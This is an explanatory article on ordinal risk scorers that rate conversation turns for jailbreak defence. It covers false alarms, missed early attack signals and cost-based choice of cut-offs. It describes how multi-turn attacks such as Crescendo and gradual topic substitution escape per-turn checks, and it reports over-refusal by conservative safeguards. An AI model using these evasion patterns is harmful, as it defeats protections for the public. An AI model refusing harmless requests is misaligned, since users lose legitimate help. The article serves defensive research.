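# Ordinal risk scores for conversation turns: false alarms and missed early attack signals

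## What a first-line risk scorer does, and the two ways it can fail

A jailbreak is a message or series of messages that gets a large language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as working malware. Developers defend against jailbreaks by training the model and by adding separate checks on what users send and what the model returns. A first-line scorer is one of these checks, a classifier that rates each turn of a conversation (one user message and its reply) before any other check runs. It is often a language model itself, with a scoring instruction. The system uses the rating to decide how closely to examine the turn, or whether to answer at all.

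In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a defence for long conversations in which a scorer rates the risk of each user message from 1 to 5. They identify two ways such a scorer can fail. If it is too sensitive, it passes false alarms to the rest of the system, which leads to needless refusals. If it isn't sensitive enough, it treats the early steps of an attack as harmless, which leaves the later stages of the defence with less evidence to add up across turns.

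### Why attackers use several messages

A single-message jailbreak puts the whole harmful request, however disguised, in front of the check at once. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the request over a conversation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes one such method, Crescendo, as an escalating sequence of innocuous requests that reaches the harmful content only after the conversation has built up enough shared context. Another method, ActorAttack, splits a forbidden goal into questions that each look harmless. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,053 test dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, built around seven attack strategies. In one of these strategies, the attacker gradually replaces the sensitive subject with neutral descriptions and pronouns. By the fifth message, the attacker might write "and how does that part work?", which is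 harmless in nearly every conversation where it appears.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the failure formally. Let g(tᵢ) be a risk score between 0 and 1 that a check computes from turn i alone, and let τ be the cut-off, the score at or above which the system acts. A conversation falls into the blind spot when it breaks the policy as a whole and yet

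max g(tᵢ) < τ, taken over all its turns,

while some other score, computed from each turn and everything before it, does reach a cut-off of its own. This last condition matters, because it requires the history to contain evidence that a better check could use. The definition also depends on τ. An operator can always empty the blind spot by lowering τ far enough, and will then flag every harmless message that scores in the same range.

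Some evidence suggests that including earlier messages can reduce both errors at once, which moving a cut-off cannot do. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) reports running one detector twice on conversations in which attackers hid instructions in a word-substitution cipher and spread them over several messages. Given only the current message, the detector flagged 51.2 per cent of the harmless conversations and missed 6.3 per cent of the attacks. Given all the user's messages so far, it flagged 22.0 per cent and missed 4.2 per cent. Ciphers are an extreme case, though, because a later message may mean little without the substitutions set up in an earlier one.

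Message-by-message checks handle some multi-turn attacks well and others badly. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) tested three published guard models that rate each prompt and each reply on its own. Between 20 and 36 per cent of the ActorAttack conversations still succeeded, as did between 26 and 44 per cent of a set written by people. None of the 50 Crescendo conversations succeeded, presumably because an escalating conversation tends to arrive at a message or a reply that is harmful on its face. However, only 10 per cent of the Crescendo conversations had succeeded with no defence at all.

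Extra turns still help attackers against newer models. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Plus as agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. With a guardrail in place, a four-turn escalation raised attack success by about 20 percentage points over single attempts on all three. The guardrail worked at the prompt level and was not a risk scorer, so the result is evidence about how hard conversations are to defend in general.

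Some deployed checks look beyond the latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers run on every request and review everything the model reads, including files and search results. THRD instead uses a scorer to rate the current message and a separate module to analyse the history.

### Verdicts, probabilities and ordinal scores

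A binary verdict is either safe or unsafe and does not show how close the case was. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 with a definite meaning. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the chance that a conversation is a jailbreak given everything up to turn t, and raises an alarm at the first turn where that chance reaches the cut-off. An ordinal score guarantees only the order of its levels. A 4 is riskier than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may be larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 2, and a 4 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of an attack.

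Unlike a bare verdict, a score with several levels allows a response between answering normally and refusing. THRD answers normally when its final score is at most 2.0, answers under added safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that. A probability with two cut-offs would also allow a middle response, so the advantage of levels over probabilities is mostly practical. People can describe in words what a 3 looks like, and a language model can apply the description without training on labelled examples.

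Microsoft's commercial Azure AI Content Safety service rates severity on an ordinal scale from 0 to 7, which *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) merges into four levels. When that study had language models grade replies on the scale, 309 of their 329 errors confused harmless replies with harmful ones, and the other 20 confused one harmful level with another. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which trains guard models to give five-level scores to images and text, finds that their errors are mainly between neighbouring levels and cautions against reading much into very small differences. A one-level error changes how a user is treated only if the cut-off lies between the two levels.

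The spacing of the levels is a design choice. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) turned OpenAI's continuous self-harm score into four ordered levels of suicide risk by cutting it at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70, points chosen by eye from a plot. It found that no fixed cut separated neighbouring levels cleanly. *FlexGuard* (2026) instead assigns each level a band on a continuous scale, 0 to 20 for the lowest and 21 to 40 for the next. The equal widths come from the scoring rubric and don't show how much the risk rises between bands. Only measurement can establish whether a score is calibrated, meaning that it matches a real frequency of attacks.

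### Counting the errors

Hu and colleagues tested their detector on 14,038 conversations. Their percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak conversations | 5,391 | 465 | 5,856 |
| Safe conversations | 231 | 7,951 | 8,182 |

The 231 safe conversations that the detector flagged are false alarms. The false-alarm rate is their share of all safe conversations, 2.8 per cent. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 92.1 per cent, and the other 465 attacks were missed. Claude Opus 4.7, which Hu and colleagues ran as a rival detector, had a recall of 78.3 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5.8 per cent, or about 1,271 missed attacks and 475 false alarms on the same conversations. Neither rate is enough to judge a detector by itself. For example, a second classifier in Qiu and Li's experiment missed no attacks because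 it flagged every conversation it received.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether one counts turns or conversations. If a scorer wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless turns, and the errors are independent, nearly 10 per cent of harmless ten-turn conversations will contain a false alarm.

The table overstates how well the detector would perform in live use. The detector had the conversation up to the last user message, so an attack counts as caught even if the detector flagged it only at the end, after an earlier reply had provided the harmful material. In live use, that attack would be a miss because it succeeded before any flag. The table also has no cell for a missed early signal, which is a turn that held usable evidence of an attack but that the scorer rated harmless, whether or not the system caught the attack later. It is hard to judge whether evidence was usable. THRD refused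 at the first turn in only 18.0 per cent of attacks on one test model and 29.1 per cent on the other, but attackers write opening messages to look innocent, and a low score is correct when nobody could tell the message from an innocent one.

Over-refusal, one of two further measures of the outcome for the user, means refusing a harmless request. A false alarm leads to over-refusal only if the system refuses because of it, and models also refuse harmless requests without a false alarm. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the small model Qwen2.5-7B refused 9.6 per cent with no defence and 12.4 per cent under THRD, so the defence added 2.8 percentage points.

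The attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output, can differ widely from the share of attacks that a check misses. In tests by Guida and colleagues, the guard model Llama Guard 3 blocked 2 per cent of the ActorAttack conversations, and 36 per cent succeeded. The remaining 62 per cent went unblocked, but the target model still produced nothing harmful.

### Filter, veto and weight

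A score has no effect until the system's designer decides how to use it. If the score acts as a filter, only flagged turns go on to a further check, as in systems that follow a low-compute classifier with one that uses more compute. If it acts as a veto, the score alone can trigger a refusal. Guida and colleagues give that power to each of four separate checks, which return categories instead of numbers so that averaging cannot dilute one strong danger signal. If the score acts as a weight, the system combines it with other evidence and acts on the total.

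One scorer can have several of these powers. In THRD the score is a weight, because the system adds to it a term for what the history and reply checks found at the previous turn. It is also partly a filter, since a medium score is one of the conditions that trigger the reply check. By Ma and colleagues' formula, a score of 4 or 5 is also a veto that brings a refusal whatever the history contains, because the formula only adds to the score and the system refuses above 3.5. They nevertheless describe the score as an estimate and not as a decision in itself.

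The effect of a scoring error depends on the power the score has. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer, and the scorer returns a 4 where a 1 would be right. Ma and colleagues give "kill the process" as an example of the wording behind THRD's false alarms, which came mostly from the scorer's sensitivity to single words. Under a filter, a second check examines the request and, if it works correctly, passes it after a few seconds' delay. Under a veto, the user gets a refusal. THRD also applies permanent refusal, which means it refuses every turn after the first refusal, so the user cannot clarify that the question was about software. Under a weight, a clean history may keep the total below the cut-off, and the user gets an answer, though perhaps a guarded one. If the system carries scores forward, the mistaken 4 also makes the next ambiguous question more likely to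 reach the cut-off.

Suppose a conversation opens with a question about why the law restricts some product, then moves to background and details, with each message phrased as a follow-up to the last reply. It ends with a request that the model would have refused at the outset. The third message contained a usable hint, but the scorer gave it a 1 when it should have given it a 3. If the system uses the score as a filter, no further check examines that turn, however capable the check is. If it uses the score as a weight, the total rises late, and the system may act a turn after the harmful reply instead of a turn before it.

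Under a veto, a miss means only that the scorer failed to refuse, and any check that runs regardless can still stop the attack. Guida and colleagues' results on Crescendo show how much the other checks can matter. Across 50 conversations, the check that judges what a request would accomplish never fired first, and the check that reads the whole transcript for escalation fired first in 48. False alarms therefore do little harm under a filter, but misses are hard to recover from. The reverse is true under a veto, as long as other checks also run.

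### Which error costs more, and for whom

Evaluating any first-line scorer requires knowing which of its errors does more damage, whom it harms, and what measurement would reveal it. False alarms harm users with harmless requests, while missed attacks can also harm people who never used the system.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it tuned conservatively, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, including both justified and false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered them in the first days. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the conservative tuning by arguing that misuse in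 biology could be catastrophic.

According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the effect of one of these false alarms depended on how the user accessed the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answered the flagged prompt. Through the programming interface, the same flag produced a refusal unless the customer had enabled a fallback.

Ma and colleagues take a similar position to Anthropic. They defend permanent refusal for settings where security comes first, but concede that it may be too conservative for general use. Their evidence cannot show how much it would affect harmless conversations, because they measured over-refusal on XSTest, whose prompts are single messages, and permanent refusal only affects the messages that follow the one that triggers it. Guida and colleagues also used XSTest, and acknowledge that they did not measure how their vetoes affect harmless conversations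 of several turns. Neither study's figures therefore include cases where a user's tenth harmless question sets off the scorer and the user gets no answers after that.

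## How a conversation turn gets a score from one to five

THRD's scorer, which Ma and colleagues call the Turn-level Risk Assessor, is a set of instructions to a language model and needs no training. At every turn, the model receives these instructions and the user's current request, but not the earlier messages. It analyses the request in two stages and returns a score from 1 to 5.

### The two stages

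Both stages come from SAGE, a defence against single-message jailbreaks. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to look first at meaning (whether the content is harmful however the user has presented it) and then at the structure of the task (whether a harmless-looking task contains a harmful one). If a user asks for a short story in which a chemist explains her work in full technical detail, the model first checks whether the chemistry is harmful, then whether the story is only a way to get it.

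Ding and colleagues designed SAGE around the finding that small models recognise more harmful requests than they refuse. When asked to judge harmful requests that one attack method had disguised, Llama-3.1-8B recognised all of them, but it resisted only 34 per cent when given the same requests as ordinary prompts. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 84 per cent of 500 prompts from another method and resisted 8 per cent. This is the main reason to ask a model for a verdict or a score before asking it for an answer. However, every prompt in both comparisons was harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would also recognise 100 per cent of them.

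Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real problem. They ran SAGE as a rival to THRD on the harmless prompts of XSTest, and got these over-refusal rates:

| Test model | No defence | THRD | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 12.4% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.0% | 18.8% | 99.6% |

SAGE refuses if either stage finds something harmful, so one mistaken suspicion is enough to cause a refusal. THRD rates the same kind of analysis on a five-level scale and refuses only above 3.5, so a mild suspicion can score a 2 or a 3 without causing a refusal. That probably explains much of the difference, although Ma and colleagues also revised THRD's prompt, but not SAGE's, to reduce false alarms. The SAGE figures also need an independent check. Ding and colleagues found that SAGE lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by one percentage point. Ma and colleagues,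 using 11 of the test's subjects, found a drop of 13.7 points for the same model.

### Which model does the scoring

Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to run the attacks and GPT-4o to judge whether they had succeeded. In their main text, they call the model behind the assessor only an "underlying evaluator model". Their timings may help identify it. On a single consumer graphics card, one call to the assessor took an average of 3.68 seconds when the model under test was Qwen2.5-7B and 3.26 seconds when it was Llama-3-8B.

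Each test model most likely scored its own incoming messages, as in SAGE. The timings don't confirm this, because a shared evaluator could also take longer over one set of messages than over another. If each model did score its own messages, THRD's results come from two different scorers, and an operator who upgraded the model would also replace the scorer, even if the prompt stayed the same.

### False alarms from single words

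Ma and colleagues attribute most of THRD's false alarms, like the one over killing a frozen process, to the assessor's reaction to single words, not to the mechanism that adds up risk over several turns. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes the same fault in a model that answers users directly. The model refused to explain the history of the Taliban because it focused on the sensitive word and ignored the rest of the request.

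However, the choice of test favours this diagnosis. XSTest's harmless prompts only sound dangerous, so a scorer's mistakes on them will mostly be responses to individual words. The single-word problem is real, but each prompt is a single message with no history, so the test could not have revealed a problem with how the scorer adds up risk over a conversation.

Ma and colleagues wrote three revisions of the assessor's prompt:

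- Variant A adds the guidance that a sensitive word alone is no sign of risk, and lists structural patterns that are.
- Variant B keeps everything in A and requires the model to consider a harmless and a harmful reading before it scores. The model must then choose the lower score unless concrete structural evidence supports the harmful reading.
- Variant C adds one instruction to the original prompt, which is to focus on the structure of the request and not on individual words.

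The main text reports only the best variant, without identifying it, and gives no figure for the original prompt, so readers can't tell how much the revisions helped or whether A's long list did better than C's single sentence. The best variant also appears to have been chosen by its XSTest result, which makes that result slightly too favorable, as with the best of several attempts on any test.

THRD added 2.8 points to each model's refusal rate on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, a net increase of only seven refusals. Ma and colleagues say that Llama-3-8B's rate of 18.8 per cent leaves room for further calibration, but 16.0 points of that come from the model itself and can't be removed by changing the assessor.

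### What a lower default gives up

Variant B defaults to the lower score in doubtful cases. For example, a patient might ask "How long does this medicine stay in the body?", but so might someone who means to harm another person. Nothing in the question's structure points to harmful intent, so the model should give the lower score, which will nearly always be right.

The early messages of a multi-turn attack are doubtful in the same way. The assessor receives only one message, so it can't detect structural evidence such as a slow escalation over four turns.

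The default can hide weak evidence in early messages, such as an unusual combination of details that few harmless users would need. The model could otherwise score such a message 2 or 3, but the default lowers the score to the one that fits the harmless reading, perhaps a 1, and the later modules receive no sign of doubt. A lower score can also prevent THRD's check on the reply from running.

XSTest can only measure the benefit of the default. To measure the drawback, one would have to compare the scores that the variants give to the early turns of attacks, ideally turns that careful human readers found slightly suspicious. If B won, its low over-refusal would be weak evidence that the assessor had become better at telling the two kinds of message apart, because part of the improvement would come simply from giving lower scores.

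### Scoring two readings without a default

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, also make a model weigh two readings, but over the whole conversation and without a default. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write an assessment before each of its replies. It begins with any signs of manipulation, from a set of 11 that includes claims of authority, gradual escalation and splitting a task into innocent parts. The model then makes the best case for a harmless reading and the best case for a hostile one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Finally it gives a score from 1 to 5, which determines the action:

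| Score | Description | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless request | Answer |
| 2 | Sensitive but harmless request | Answer |
| 3 | Heading in a harmful direction | Answer within limits |
| 4 | Disguised request for something harmful | Refuse |
| 5 | Openly harmful request | Refuse |

The second level can avoid the single-word problem because it lets the model acknowledge that a subject is sensitive without restricting the answer. Rating both readings also preserves information that Variant B would lose. A doubtful case might get a 6 for one reading and a 5 for the other, whereas Variant B would record only a low score.

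Miah and colleagues took their training labels from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They split each attack conversation into one example per turn, so that the early turns had their own labels. The training data also included 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, to discourage over-refusal.

In the second phase of training, the model earned 1 point for the right score. It lost 0.2 for a score one level too high, 0.4 for a score one level too low, and 1 for anything further off. Miah and colleagues penalise low scores more heavily because they consider a missed attack the greater danger, which is the opposite of Variant B's preference. However, the effect on an undecided model is slight. Suppose it hesitates between two neighbouring levels, and the higher one is right with probability p. The average rewards are:

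- for guessing high, p − 0.2(1 − p)
- for guessing low, (1 − p) − 0.4p

Guessing high pays better once p exceeds 6/13, or about 46 per cent. With equal penalties the tipping point would be 50 per cent.

The penalties also don't depend on whether a mistake changes the action. Confusing a 4 with a 5 carries the same penalty as confusing a 3 with a 4, although only the second mistake affects the user. A separate part of the reward, which compares the reply with the right action, partly compensates for this.

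Seven multi-turn attack methods succeeded against TRACE in an average of 14.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 74.9 per cent against the undefended model and 31.4 per cent against the best rival defence. Miah and colleagues had used five of these methods to generate training data. On tests of over-refusal, the model complied with an average of 93.3 per cent of requests. These figures are for the whole system, including the training on attack conversations, so they don't show how much scoring two readings helps. TRACE also requires developers to train the model that answers users, while an operator of THRD can change the scorer by editing a prompt.

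### Cutting a continuous score into levels

Trained classifiers usually give a continuous number, as do probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The designer then decides where each level begins, as *Beyond the Flag* did with OpenAI's self-harm score. This avoids asking a model to choose a level, but the number may not measure the right thing.

Many guard models give only a verdict of safe or unsafe. Developers can still extract a number from such a model by comparing how strongly it favours each word. *FlexGuard* uses the formula

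p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀)),

where z₁ is the model's raw score for "unsafe" and z₀ its raw score for "safe". The result shows how sure the model is of its verdict, which is different from how serious the content is. A mild insult may clearly break a rule against insults, while a veiled request for something dangerous may be hard to call.

*FlexGuard* tested this number against three definitions of unsafe content, from strict to loose, and chose a separate cut-off for each using examples kept apart from the test. Changing the cut-off did not make confidence a good measure of severity. The guard model Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was still 19.2 per cent lower under the loose definition than under the strict one.

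*FlexGuard*'s alternative is to train a model on severity itself. A strong language model first rates each training example from 0 to 100 with a written rubric. Because these ratings sometimes contradict the safe or unsafe label in the original dataset, a correction rescales each one into a range reserved for that label. If r′ is the original rating and the range for the label runs from a to b, the corrected score is

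r = a + (r′/100)(b − a).

The correction keeps the order of examples that share a label, and prevents an example labelled safe from ending up in the unsafe range.

The trained score therefore still begins as a language model's rating, as TRACE's does. Training can pass on that model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. People also don't always agree with a model's labels. When *FlexGuard* had annotators check a model's proposed category and severity labels for its test set, agreement was 69.9 per cent for prompts and 63.2 per cent for replies.

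### How language models use rating scales

Language models often use only part of the scale they are given. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 models rate pairs of replies to 5,000 prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred reply often scored above 8 and the other only slightly less, which produced many ties. Scores also changed when the models rated the same reply again.

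In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 25.4 per cent of the ratings that humans gave essays were 4s or 5s. Five related automatic judges each gave those scores in at most 9.3 per cent of their ratings for any trait they graded. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided both ends of the scale.

The ratings in these studies cluster at different points on the scale, so an operator can't use them to predict where a particular risk scorer's ratings will cluster. The operator has to plot that scorer's ratings to find out. If the scorer almost never gives a 4 or a 5, a refusal cut-off of 3.5 will let most attacks through, even if the scorer ranks them above every harmless message.

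*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because one of its tasks was to rate how toxic a sentence is. The researchers combined 10 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with four numerical scales and three levels of detail in the prompt. They converted all ratings to a scale from 1 to 7, then compared the models' ratings of 521 sentences with those of human annotators. Most combinations did well, with an average bias of only 0.16 points in either direction.

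Some design choices had much larger effects than that average. Changing only the numerical scale shifted the bias by up to 0.93 points, or about 0.6 of a level on a scale from 1 to 5. A scale from −3 to 3 caused most of this shift, probably because its zero reads as "neutral" rather than moderately toxic. The other scales differed by only 0.07 points on average.

Changing only the model shifted the bias by up to 0.53 points. Each model tended to rate either too high or too low, for both toxicity and sentiment. No model was consistently the best. GLM-5.3, for example, ranked first of the ten in four combinations of prompt and scale but ninth in two others. In a system like THRD, the same prompt and cut-off can therefore be strict with one model and lenient with another. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation on toxicity by 35 per cent, but would require two extra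 calls per turn in a live system.

More detailed prompts brought the toxicity ratings closer to the human ones, reducing the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points. When the models judged whether exam answers were correct, detailed prompts hardly affected accuracy but cut wrongly accepted answers from 81.3 to 52.4 per cent of all errors. Judging answers differs from judging risk, but the result is a reason to measure both false alarms and missed signals whenever someone rewrites a scorer's prompt. Variants A and B add much more detail than C, and could shift the balance between the two errors in ways that their wording doesn't suggest.

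Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested two trained toxicity classifiers. On average, Detoxify rated the sentences 1.03 points too low and Perspective API rated them 0.82 points too low. Part of the gap may come from rescaling the classifiers' outputs, because Perspective gives the probability that a text is toxic, which does not measure how toxic it is.

It is unclear whether five levels is a good number. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5, across six varied benchmarks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found slightly smaller errors on scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 than on their two seven-level scales. The two studies used different tasks and statistics, and neither had models rate jailbreaks.

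An operator can test whether a scorer follows the descriptions of the levels or the numbers attached to them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the scale, so that 5 would mean harmless on a risk scale, and converts the scores back afterward. It compares the disagreement between the two versions with the disagreement between repeated runs of one version. If reversing the scale causes more disagreement than repetition does, the numbers themselves are affecting the scores.

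Ma and colleagues' first-turn results partly show how THRD's assessor uses its scale, because at that turn there is no history to add and the system's final score is the assessor's score alone. In attack conversations, 49.3 per cent of first turns scored between 2 and 3, and 36.8 per cent between 3 and 4. THRD's cut-offs are 2.0 and 3.5, so a model that rated messages half a level higher or lower could change how the system treats a large share of these openings.

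## Choosing the cut-off: costs and base rates

The same scorer can need different cut-offs in different services. A homework helper for schools and a general assistant with millions of users receive different numbers of attacks, and a mistake does different damage in each. An operator with even rough estimates of the number of attacks and the damage from mistakes can calculate a cut-off.

### The cost rule

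Let π be the base rate, the share of all turns that belong to attacks. At a given cut-off, the scorer misses a share m of the attack turns and flags a share f of the harmless ones. If each miss costs C_M and each false alarm costs C_F, the expected cost per turn is

π × C_M × m + (1 − π) × C_F × f.

Lowering the cut-off reduces m and raises f. The best cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs, K = C_M / C_F, so the operator only has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss.

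The calculation is easiest one score level at a time. Suppose a share a of attack turns and a share h of harmless turns get a certain score. If the system acts on that score, it pays for the harmless turns, which cost (1 − π) × C_F × h. If it doesn't act, it pays for the attacks, which cost π × C_M × a. Acting is cheaper when

a / h > (1 − π) / (π × K).

The left side is the score's likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the score is among attacks than among harmless turns. The right side is the same for every score. If the likelihood ratio rises with each level, a single cut-off can separate the scores worth acting on from the rest. But if attackers learned to write messages that score 3, the ratio for a 3 could exceed the ratio for a 4. It might then be worth acting on 3s and 5s but not on 4s, which no single cut-off allows.

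The rule is simpler for scorers that give probabilities. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which is about alerts reviewed by corporate security teams, recommends acting when the calibrated probability of an attack is at least C_F / (C_F + C_M), or 1 / (1 + K). With K = 100, the system should act on any turn with at least about a 1 per cent chance of being an attack. The formula omits the base rate because a calibrated probability already includes it. The paper also recommends escalating very uncertain alerts slightly below the threshold, which in effect raises K for those alerts.

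### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A scorer rates turns from 1 to 5, and 1 per cent of turns belong to attacks. The last column gives the chance that a turn with a given score belongs to an attack.

| Score | Share of harmless turns | Share of attack turns | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
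| 3 | 10% | 30% | 3 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 4% | 15% | 3.75 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 1% | 15% | 15 | 13.2% |

With a base rate of 1 per cent, (1 − π) / π is 99, so a score should trigger action if its likelihood ratio exceeds 99 / K:

- K = 10 requires a ratio above 9.9, which only a 5 has.
- K = 30 requires 3.3, so the best cut-off is 4.
- K = 50 requires 1.98, so the best cut-off is 3.
- K = 100 requires 0.99, so the best cut-off is 2.

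Adding up the costs directly gives the same answers. Of 10,000 turns, 100 belong to attacks and 9,900 are harmless. A cut-off of 4 flags 5 per cent of the harmless turns, or 495, and misses 70 attack turns. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 30, the total is 495 + 30 × 70 = 2,595. The table gives the totals for the other cases, with the lowest cost for each K in bold.

| Cut-off | False alarms | Misses | K = 10 | K = 30 | K = 50 | K = 100 |
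|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99 | 85 | **949** | 2,649 | 4,349 | 8,599 |
| 4 | 495 | 70 | 1,195 | **2,595** | 3,995 | 7,495 |
| 3 | 1,485 | 40 | 1,885 | 2,685 | **3,485** | 5,485 |
| 2 | 3,960 | 10 | 4,060 | 4,260 | 4,460 | **4,960** |

At K = 10, ignoring the scorer gives a total loss of 1,000, and even the best cut-off reduces that only slightly. Below K = 6.6, ignoring the scorer gives the lowest loss.

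Small mistakes about K often don't matter much. At K = 30, the costs of the three best cut-offs are within 4 per cent of each other. But an operator who makes a large mistake, assuming that K is 10 when it is really 100, will choose a cut-off of 5 and incur a cost of 8,599 instead of 4,960.

A mistake about the base rate has the same effect as a mistake about K, because the rule multiplies the two. If K is 100 but only one turn in 1,000 belongs to an attack, the required ratio rises from 0.99 to 9.99, and the best cut-off moves from 2 to 5.

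One weakness of the rule is that it gives every false alarm the same weight, however many others there are. In the example, the recommended cut-off at K = 100 flags 40 per cent of harmless turns. If each flag brought a refusal, many users would leave, and the service would lose much more than it would from 3,960 isolated refusals. An operator can correct for this by also limiting the total false-alarm rate.

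Operators can skip the likelihood ratios and try every cut-off on past data. *SecureBank* (2025) does this for bank fraud, with a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a missed fraud. The cut-off with the lowest total cost gave 34 false alarms and 13 missed frauds, for a total of 34 + 50 × 13 = 684. *SecureBank* acknowledges that the two costs are assumed, not measured. The past data must also contain the same share of attacks as live traffic, or be corrected for the difference.

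### What a flag means when attacks are rare

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate don't depend on how common attacks are, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) notes in evaluating detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads). Precision, the share of flagged cases that really are attacks, does depend on it. If r is the recall, then

precision = π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × f).

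Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, tested a formula that adds up suspicious phrases over a conversation. It caught 534 of 588 attacks, a recall of 90.8 per cent, and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.20 per cent. Of the 655 flagged conversations, 81.5 per cent were therefore attacks. However, attacks made up 5.5 per cent of the test set. With the same two error rates and fewer attacks, precision would fall as follows:

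| Share of conversations that are attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 5.5% (the test set) | 81.5% |
| 1% | 43.3% |
| 0.1% | 7.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.75% |

At the lowest of these base rates, a million conversations would contain 100 attacks. The system would catch about 91 of them and flag about 12,000 harmless conversations. The 81.5 per cent precision applies to a service where about one conversation in 18 is an attack, so it supports Corll's conclusion that the list of phrases is specific enough for production use only for services with a similar attack rate. The recall is also uncertain because nearly all the attack conversations were assembled from sentences in a collection of single-message attacks.

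A scorer with low precision can still be worth using. Acting on a flag is worthwhile on average if K exceeds the number of false alarms per attack caught, which is about 132 at a base rate of one in 10,000. That may be too many if each flag leads to a refusal and most attacks do little damage, but it may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check that takes a few seconds.

Other detectors also become less precise when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one prompt-injection detector's precision fell from 89.3 to 7.0 per cent when the share of attacks dropped from one in 10 cases to one in 1,000. A second detector's precision fell from 81.3 to 3.8 per cent. The long-conversation test by Hu and colleagues is even further from normal traffic, since 42 per cent of its conversations are jailbreaks. By their counts, 95.9 per cent of flagged conversations were jailbreaks. If only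 one conversation in 10,000 were a jailbreak and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.3 per cent of flagged conversations would be jailbreaks.

That estimate may be too pessimistic, because Hu and colleagues deliberately included harmless conversations that resemble attacks in their length, changes of topic and growing complexity. Ordinary traffic should contain fewer of these and so produce fewer false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect. With attacks at 2 per cent of cases, one detector had a precision of 11.7 per cent when all the harmless cases were ordinary, 7.6 per cent when 27 per cent of them were difficult, and 3.9 per cent when all of them were difficult. The detector ranked attacks above harmless cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than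 a randomly chosen harmless case, so it measures discrimination and does not depend on the base rate.

Few operators know their base rate precisely, since missed attacks don't appear in their records. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are more concentrated. Operators can restrict the slower checks behind a first-line scorer in this way, but not the scorer itself, because it rates every turn.

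### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

Instead of estimating K, many developers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, often 1 or 5 per cent, and set the cut-off that produces it on a sample of harmless messages. This is simple and needs no examples of attacks, but it still implies a value of K. In the invented example, a limit of 1 per cent gives a cut-off of 5, which is the best choice if K is between about 7 and 26. If only one turn in 10,000 belonged to an attack, the same limit would be best for K between about 670 and 2,670. A developer who uses 1 per cent for every service may therefore be giving misses very different weights on services with different attack rates, perhaps without intending to.

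The limit may also not hold in live use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read the internal state of four small open models. They set each cut-off to flag 5 per cent of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent of the harmless user prompts, depending on the model. Each cut-off came from only 200 prompts, so some error was likely, but chance alone would rarely produce a rate above about 9 per cent.

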